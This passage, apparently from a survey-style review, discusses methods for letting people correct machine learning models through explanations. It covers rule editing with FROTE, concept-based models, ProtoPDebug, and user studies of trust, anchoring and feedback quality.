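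*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) puts the edit into the training data instead. It can first relabel or remove old examples that contradict the new rule. It then takes an example that the rule covers, picks one of its five nearest neighbours under the same rule, and creates a new example between them. From a 27-year-old applicant who earns 55,000 and a 29-year-old who earns 61,000, it might create a 28-year-old who earns 58,000, with the label "approve". If the data contain too few applicants under 30, FROTE drops conditions from the rule until it finds enough examples to start from, and then adjusts the examples it creates to fit the full rule. It retrains the model after each batch and keeps the batch only if this improves a score that combines agreement with the edited rules and performance on cases outside them.

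| Data and model | Overlay, soft | Overlay, hard | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer, LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushrooms, logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushrooms, random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushrooms, LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |

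*Average change in the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, over 50 runs with three edited rules each, from Alkan and colleagues.*

The hard version followed the edited rules more often than the soft one but did very badly on cases outside them. This is probably because Overlay assumes the opposite label for any case that satisfies the original rule but not the edited one. That assumption is sensible when a lender raises its minimum age, since the lender now wants to reject the people the new rule excludes. But Alkan and colleagues simulated users by altering rules at random, for instance by changing "at most" to "at least", which can exclude a large and varied group. Their comparison is therefore a better guide to drastic edits than to small ones like a change in the minimum age.

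FROTE's own gains are small. Across eight data sets, the average gain from adding synthetic examples ranged from zero to 0.056, and on the mushroom data the gains were about as large as the variation between runs. Gains tended to be larger when the training data contained few or no cases under the new rule, as happens after a change of policy. FROTE may also retrain the model up to 200 times, whereas Overlay takes effect at once. Alkan and colleagues suggest that a user might patch the model first and build the change into it later, before there are too many patches to maintain.

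Edited rules can also conflict. If one loan officer approves everyone over 26 with a good income and another rejects everyone without a permanent job, some applicants fall under both rules. Overlay assumes this never happens. Alkan and colleagues offer three solutions: exclude the overlap from both rules, give it its own rule with averaged probabilities, or ask the officers to agree. Conflicts were common in their simulations. For some data sets, they could not find 15 or 20 compatible rules among 500.

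Neither paper tested its method on people. Teso and colleagues cite a 2022 tic-tac-toe study in which participants who could add, edit and delete rules were more satisfied with the system, though satisfaction is not evidence that their edits were good.

### From pixels to concepts

Most rule-based methods use only the original features of the data, which limits them to tables. A person can read and edit a rule about the named columns of a loan application, such as age and income. A picture's only original features are its pixels, and a person can't interpret a condition on the brightness of a single pixel.

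Teso and colleagues imagine an attribution map that highlights a red sports car. The model may have relied on the object being a car, a sports car or red, but the map looks the same in each case because all three properties share the same pixels. A user who objects only to the model's use of colour therefore can't single it out by marking pixels.

A concept-based model makes these properties explicit. It computes

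$$y = f(c_1(x), \ldots, c_k(x))$$

where x is the picture, each c_j(x) measures how strongly one concept is present, and f makes the decision from these values alone. The functions c_j are usually neural networks, while f is simple enough to read, most often a weighted sum.

Such a model can go wrong in two places. For example, a model might decide whether a car is a sports car from two concepts, "low body" and "red", and answer yes if their weighted sum exceeds 0.5. Its input is a red family car, whose body is not low.

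| | Wrong weighting | Badly learned concept |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "low body" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Value of "red" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weights on "low body" and "red" | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 and 0 |
| Score | 0.03 + 0.63 = 0.66 | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Correction | Change the weights to 1 and 0 | Teach the model that this body is not low |
| Score after correction | 0.1 | 0.1, if "low body" falls to 0.1 |

*A worked example of two faults that produce the same wrong answer.*

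If the weighting is wrong, both concept values are accurate, so retraining the concepts would achieve nothing. In the case of the badly learned concept, the weights are already right, but the network detects low bodies partly by their red paint, perhaps because most sports cars in its training data were red. Removing the weight on "low body" would make the model reject every sports car as well. A user therefore has to find out which part is at fault before correcting it, as Teso and colleagues recommend.

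Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, focused on the weighting. They built CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but randomly coloured in the test scenes, so the confounder is a property of an object that the model should look at. In another class, a small sphere is always metal in training but may be rubber in the test scenes. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four with confounders.

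They compared a standard image network, corrected by marking the relevant objects, with a network that first turns the scene into a list of objects and their shape, size, colour and material. The simulated user corrected the second network by marking the relevant properties in that list, and a penalty pushed the network's attributions towards them.

| Test accuracy | No feedback | With feedback |
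|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, pixels | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, concepts | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, pixels | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, concepts | 91.0% | 95.0% |

*Results of Stammer and colleagues.*

Marking pixels hardly helped on CLEVR-Hans3, as the red sports car example suggests. But on CLEVR-Hans7 it helped slightly more than concept feedback did, so pixel feedback can work even when a confounder shares its pixels with a relevant object. The concept network also had an advantage before any feedback, because its object detector had already learned colours and materials from labelled scenes. Even so, using concepts did not by itself stop the network from relying on the confounders. Its accuracy was 98.6% on CLEVR-Hans3 scenes that contained them and 81.7% on scenes that did not.

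When Stammer and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the true list of objects, the corrected network came close to perfect accuracy. Most of the errors that remained after feedback on CLEVR-Hans3 therefore came from the concepts, and correcting the weighting could not remove them.

They also tried a single correction for all scenes, which told the network never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. A general rule saves the user a great deal of work, but it can also reduce accuracy in cases it wasn't meant to correct.

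Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, corrected the concepts themselves. A part-prototype network classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with patches it has stored from training pictures, such as a particular kind of wing. Nobody names these concepts in advance. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows the user each stored patch with the training pictures that match it best, and the user clicks to reject a patch of sky or branches or to approve a good one. ProtoPDebug then retrains the network with a penalty on any stored patch that resembles a rejected one:

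$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y} \max_{p,\,f}\ \text{act}(p, f)$$

Here v is the number of classes, p runs over the stored patches of class y, f runs over the patches rejected for that class, and act(p, f) is large when p and f are similar. Because the penalty stays in place, the network cannot easily relearn the same confounder. An opposite term rewards similarity to approved patches.

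Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training pictures of three of five bird species. After three corrections, one per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained without squares. A competing method that penalises stored patches for matching irrelevant pixels did not improve with three marked pictures, and did not perform as well as that network even when every training picture was marked.

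The gains were smaller on real backgrounds. For five species that the network tended to recognise by their surroundings, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of each patch's activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. New confounders appeared during correction. After the user rejected some tree branches, the network began to rely on a chain, and correcting this took another round.

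A harder test used networks that had learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from annotations and other traces of how hospitals took the images. Correcting them raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other sources. The improvement is large, but the result is still poor. If 0.54 is the score for the COVID class, a classifier that called every image positive would score 0.51.

### What a concept means

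A ProtoPDebug user decides what a patch represents by looking at it. Other concept-based models name their concepts, but a named concept may not match what a person means by the name. The "low body" detector in the worked example partly detected paint. Teso and colleagues list this among the open problems. They note that it is often unclear which concepts a task needs or how to make a model learn them in an understandable form, and that flaws in learned concepts are hard to spot.

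A model can also learn the wrong concepts when there are no confounders. Suppose a driving model must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the developer has correctly programmed this rule as f. If the network swaps the two concepts, labelling red lights "pedestrian" and pedestrians "red light", it still stops in the right cases, because "A or B" is the same as "B or A". More training pictures with perfect stop labels therefore cannot reveal the mistake. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model reaches the right answers by applying the right rule to concepts with the wrong meaning. Using the same concepts for another task can expose the mistake. If the car must also sound its horn for pedestrians, the swapped model will sound it at red lights. Labelling the concepts directly in a few pictures would also reveal the swap.

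Teso, Emanuele Marconato and Andrea Passerini have studied what makes a model's concepts match a person's. Their 2023 work influenced a more recent attempt at a definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a description together with the set of things it fits. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words fit the same things, while translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. By this standard, the driving model's "red light" is not a sound translation of the human concept, because it fits pictures of pedestrians.

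*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. For example, someone who knows the driving model's stopping rule can predict its every stop and still be wrong about why it stops.

The definition makes clear what to check, but only one of the model's two parts is easy to check. With ten yes-or-no concepts, f has 1,024 possible inputs, and a person or a program can go through them all. The functions that extract the concepts take the whole picture as input, and even a 10×10 grid of black-or-white pixels allows about 10³⁰ pictures, too many to check. In practice, developers train the extractors to match human labels for each concept, and those labels can have confounders of their own.

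A person can help define a concept when the individual inputs, unlike pixels, have meanings. Teso and colleagues describe a method by Lage and Doshi-Velez in which a medical expert judges, for example, whether the drug lorazepam is relevant to the concept "depression".

### How people use concepts

Concept-based models also allow a more immediate correction, called an intervention, in which the user changes a concept's value for one case and f recalculates the answer. In the worked example, lowering "low body" from 0.8 to 0 corrects the answer for that family car, but the model will make the same mistake with the next one. Earlier automated tests had shown that replacing wrong concept values with the true ones makes models more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also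 works when people choose the changes.

In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures of skin conditions with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that was either 98.9% or 81.3% accurate. Some players saw only the advice, some also saw the concepts (such as the total value of their cards), and some could change the concepts with sliders.

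Only seven of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players given sliders used them. The experts made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Their own accuracy was nearly the same whether they intervened (78.6%) or not (78.0%), though a group of 12 is too small to detect anything but a large effect.

The blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they intervened and 77.1% of the others. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, so some of this additional trust may have been misplaced. Simply seeing the concepts did help. Players with the better model were 91.0% accurate with concepts and 84.6% without them, while those with the worse model were 81.4% accurate with concepts and 78.1% without them.

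Interventions often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. Furby and colleagues infer that the model and the participants relied on different concepts. This is plausible, but many of the changes were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classify 45 of the experts' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243 as other kinds of adjustment, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what would happen. Participants also chose when to intervene, and may have done so mainly in difficult cases. The experts' initial agreement with the model was 65.6% in the cases where they intervened and 81.8% in the rest.

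## The open problems and what later studies found

Researchers tested most of the methods above on simulated users. Real people are less predictable, as Furby and colleagues found when they gave people sliders. Teso and colleagues had expected such difficulties. In their survey, they sort the open problems into six groups: human factors, the meaning and faithfulness of explanations, abstraction, trust, the effort and quality of annotation, and evaluation. Concept-based models already face the problem of abstraction, which is finding concepts that a model and a person both understand. The other five affect any method that asks people to correct explanations.

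### Faithfulness

A correction is useful only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it shows what the model really relies on. For example, a model might recognise a wolf by the pine trees behind it while the explainer highlights the snow. The user marks the snow as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of the picture with random values in place of the snow. The model never used the snow, so the copies correct nothing. They also strengthen the model's reliance on the pines, because each copy shows another wolf in front of them, while the user believes the problem is solved. Teso and colleagues therefore call requests for such corrections deceptive as well as wasteful. If the explainer instead highlights the wolf itself, the user approves the explanation and the model goes on relying on the pines.

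Some gradient-based explainers ignore information in the top layers of a network, and small changes to the input, the model or an explainer's settings can produce a very different explanation. Because LIME's results vary from run to run, Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the parts it selected most often. This makes the explanation more stable, but LIME can still select the same wrong part in all ten runs.

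Users can misinterpret even a transparent model. People often read the weights of a linear model as the importance of each input, which is valid only if the inputs vary independently. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of experience, measured on scales where the two always have the same value. Weights of 3 and −2 then give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 0. A user who sees the −2 would object that the model penalises experience, although applicants in the data with more experience always score higher.

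According to the survey, some unfaithfulness in explanations is unavoidable. A full account of a complex model would overwhelm the user, so a readable explanation has to simplify. Accurate explanations can also take a long time to compute, and people lose patience when they have to wait after every answer. Faster explainers rely on approximations.

Faithfulness is hard to check from explanations alone. Gradients and LIME disagreed in the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, which showed this difficulty. Test pictures with a randomised patch are a better check, but somebody has to suspect the patch before making them.

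### Trust

Explanations are supposed to help people trust good models and distrust bad ones. According to Teso and colleagues, user studies support the second half of this claim better than the first.

Teso and Kersting put the question to 17 students from an introductory course on deep learning. They told the students that a 3×3 black-and-white picture was positive if its two top corners were white, then showed them three training sessions of five rounds each. Every session had the same pictures, labels and predictions (three wrong, then two right), and only the explanations differed. One session had no explanations. In another, the highlighted pixels settled on the two top corners from the fourth round onwards, and in the third they never did.

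| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations do not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check ten more pictures? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

*Results of the questionnaire by Teso and Kersting.*

Most students sensibly stopped believing in the system when its explanations stayed wrong, even though its last two predictions were right. But the rise from 35% to 65% was from six students to eleven. Every student saw all three sessions, so one session may have influenced the answers about the next. The students also knew the right rule in advance and did not correct anything themselves.

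Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, had people train a real model. Their 36 participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000, and a logistic regression model retrained after each answer. Twelve participants saw only the record, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the features behind it. Each participant judged 20 records for an early model, which started with two labelled records, and 20 for a late model, which had already learned from 200 more. The early models ended at about 65% accuracy and the late ones at about 80%.

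On a five-point scale, participants who saw the chart rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 and in the late one at 2.99. Those who saw only the record gave 3.14 and 3.00, so they could not tell which model was better. The chart lowered trust in the weaker early model and barely changed trust in the late one, which is the pattern the survey describes.

Correcting a system may itself affect trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 people 90 pictures in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, with 18 mistakes. One group only judged whether each result was right. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the system would learn from this, but the researchers had prepared all the results beforehand. Over three rounds,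 accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it had improved. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better because fixing one takes longer than approving a correct result. Both groups saw the same boxes and neither saw any reasoning, so the experiment tested only the effect of correcting. Teso and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that seeing a machine's internal reasoning can reduce trust.

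A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), weakens even that conclusion. It reused part of the earlier data and added new groups to separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the system learns. Among the 107 participants, neither had a significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract still reports lower trust. The difference in estimated accuracy was of borderline significance, but people who corrected boxes thought that the system had changed more for the worse.

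Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, came closer to explanatory interactive learning. A system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each decision, and one group corrected that list. Correcting it had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. All groups, including those who gave no feedback, thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face detector result to subjectivity. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel like shaping the system, whereas deleting a box fixes an obvious error. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in material, in length and in whether people corrected the output or the reasons for it.

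The survey warns that people can also create misplaced trust deliberately, by manipulating explanations to make an unfair or faulty model look sound, and that existing defences do not yet guarantee safety. In interactive learning, this would also keep users from correcting the model, because they cannot object to a reason they never see. Penalties on attributions may hide a reason by accident, as apparently happened with the skin-lesion pictures in the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues.

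### Misreadings and first impressions

A faithful explanation can still fail if the reader misunderstands it. The bar chart in the income experiment was exact, since each bar was the value of a feature multiplied by its weight in the model. An extra bar showed the base rate, which counted against a high income because most people earn less than $80,000. This bar confused some participants, one of whom objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000". EluciDebug's users had similar trouble with the influence of folder size.

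Explanations can also be too persuasive. Ghai and colleagues compared participants who saw only the prediction with those who also saw the chart. The chart improved the labels given by people who had done well in practice trials, but it made those who had done badly more likely to accept wrong predictions. These subgroups had only about six people each, but the finding is a problem for systems meant to learn from ordinary users, who often lack the knowledge to notice a faulty explanation.

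First impressions may also bias users. A model that learns interactively tends to make most of its mistakes early, and users who have seen many mistakes may later reject good explanations. They may also approve bad explanations if the first ones they saw were good.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects, and asked them to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. Half began with rules involving things the system recognised well, and the other half with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied too much on the search results. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the system's accuracy on the things it recognised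 well.

Explanations did not remove either effect. They made students more confident when predicting what the system would recognise, but not more accurate. Students were correct about 60% of the time with or without explanations, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

If order influenced corrections in the same way, the order in which a system asks its questions could spoil the feedback. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, including Teso, tested this in two experiments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture had led an AI system to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, and half of the pictures were much harder than the others. The system was fictitious,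 and its wrong boxes either missed the face or overlapped a quarter of it.

The first experiment had 359 participants and used a single session of 40 pictures. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall for everyone, but accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

In the second experiment, 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 pictures each. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. After a five-second pause, during which the system supposedly learned from users' feedback, all groups saw the same second session, with 60% of the boxes right.

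| | Early boxes worse | Constant | Early boxes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One session** | | | |
| Accuracy of feedback | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes on hard pictures | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the system (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second of two sessions** | | | |
| Accuracy of feedback | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with all boxes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
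| Rating of the system (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

*Results of Pesenti and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of the face's true box that the participant's box covered. Agreement is the overlap between the participant's box and the system's.*

Order had a clear effect only on hard pictures with wrong boxes, within a single session. People who had seen many errors early stayed a little closer to the right answer, with an agreement of 0.19 instead of 0.24. Moving every wrong box exactly onto the face would have scored about 0.13. Accuracy also differed slightly between right and wrong boxes, but these differences were inconsistent across the two experiments, and Pesenti and colleagues think they may be noise. They conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to explanatory interactive learning.

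The conclusion is well supported for this task, because the samples were large and the experiments measured what people did as well as what they thought of the system. The results probably differ from those of the cooking study because the tasks were different. Nourani's students could not correct the system, and they chose which videos to inspect, so a good first impression could lead them to check less. Pesenti's participants had to respond to every picture and could see the evidence as they did so.

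But finding a face is a simple visual task that needs no expertise. Early impressions could matter more in medical diagnosis or loan decisions, where the user may be unsure of the right reasons. The system also never learned from the feedback, so the experiments show that people gave similar corrections in each condition, but not whether those corrections would have improved a model. Difficulty mattered far more than order, with accuracy in the first experiment at 0.88 on easy pictures and 0.62 on hard ones.

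### Effort and quality

Teso and colleagues point out that people make mistakes in explanations as well as labels, and that a wrong explanation may do more damage because it carries more information. On the hard photographs in the first experiment, agreement averaged only 0.67 when the box was already right, so people often moved correct boxes partly or wholly off the face. In a real interactive loop, some of those corrections would have trained the model to use the wrong part of the image.

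Active learning makes labeling mistakes more likely because it selects difficult cases. In the income experiment, participants chose between two possible labels, and their choices matched the census records 62% to 67% of the time for the early model but only 54% to 59% for the late one. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, reached 75%. Explanations also took effort. Participants who saw the chart rated the mental workload for the early model at 3.00 out of 5, compared with 2.08 for those who saw only the record, although the increase was statistically reliable only for people with some knowledge of AI.

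The chart did not produce a better model. In all three groups, early models gained about 12 to 14 percentage points from 20 answers, and late models gained practically nothing. Participants could rate and criticise the model's reasons, but it learned only from the labels, so the experiment does not test whether correcting explanations is worth the extra work.

Marking the relevant part of a picture takes longer than choosing a label, so a system should request an explanation only when a label is not enough. This requires a query strategy, a rule for choosing which example to show and whether to request a label, an explanation or both. The usual strategy of picking uncertain cases does not work well here because it skips predictions that are confident and correct but rely on a confounder.

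The survey called this problem "completely unexplored" in 2023, which is slightly too strong. Ghai and colleagues describe an earlier tool, DUALIST, in which people label documents and mark words that indicate a topic, but do not correct the model's explanation of a prediction. Teso and Kersting had also proposed using SP-LIME, an extension of LIME that picks a small set of examples whose explanations together cover the features a model uses most.

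In more recent work on gender classification, Satriani and colleagues favour asking about confident, correct predictions. Their simulation already had the labels, but in practice someone would first have to confirm that a confident prediction was correct. The strategy also does not identify which of the many correct predictions rest on bad reasons.

### Simulated users and simulated models

Most studies in the field use simulated users for practical reasons. A study with people requires recruitment, careful design and software that can take in feedback quickly, and people's feedback varies so much that researchers may not learn much about a method from one task and one study. With simulated users, researchers can run the same test 50 times and control exactly which corrections the model receives. Teso and colleagues ask for standard tasks and measures and cite the benchmark by Friedrich and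 colleagues as a start, but that benchmark also relies on simulated feedback.

The simulated annotator in the CAIPI experiments always gives the right label and marks every part that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the synthetic copies less weight in that case.

Real people also want to give other kinds of feedback. Participants in the income experiment wrote 258 comments on the model's explanations, and about 55% were specific enough to use. In 81 comments, they wanted to adjust a feature's weight, for example because marriage counted for too much. Only 28 asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse a feature's effect, and of these, CAIPI accepts only removal. Another ten were about combinations of features, such as years of education mattering little above a certain age. The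 comments about weights typically mentioned a single feature, whereas the simulated annotator lists every fault at once.

Studies with real people often simplify the machine's side of the interaction. Honeycutt and Pesenti and their colleagues used systems that only appeared to learn, so that every participant would see the same results. This makes the groups comparable, but it removes the stage at which a correction changes the model and the user sees the new explanation. Kulesza and colleagues included that stage when they tested EluciDebug, but only for a simple classifier whose weights people could edit directly.
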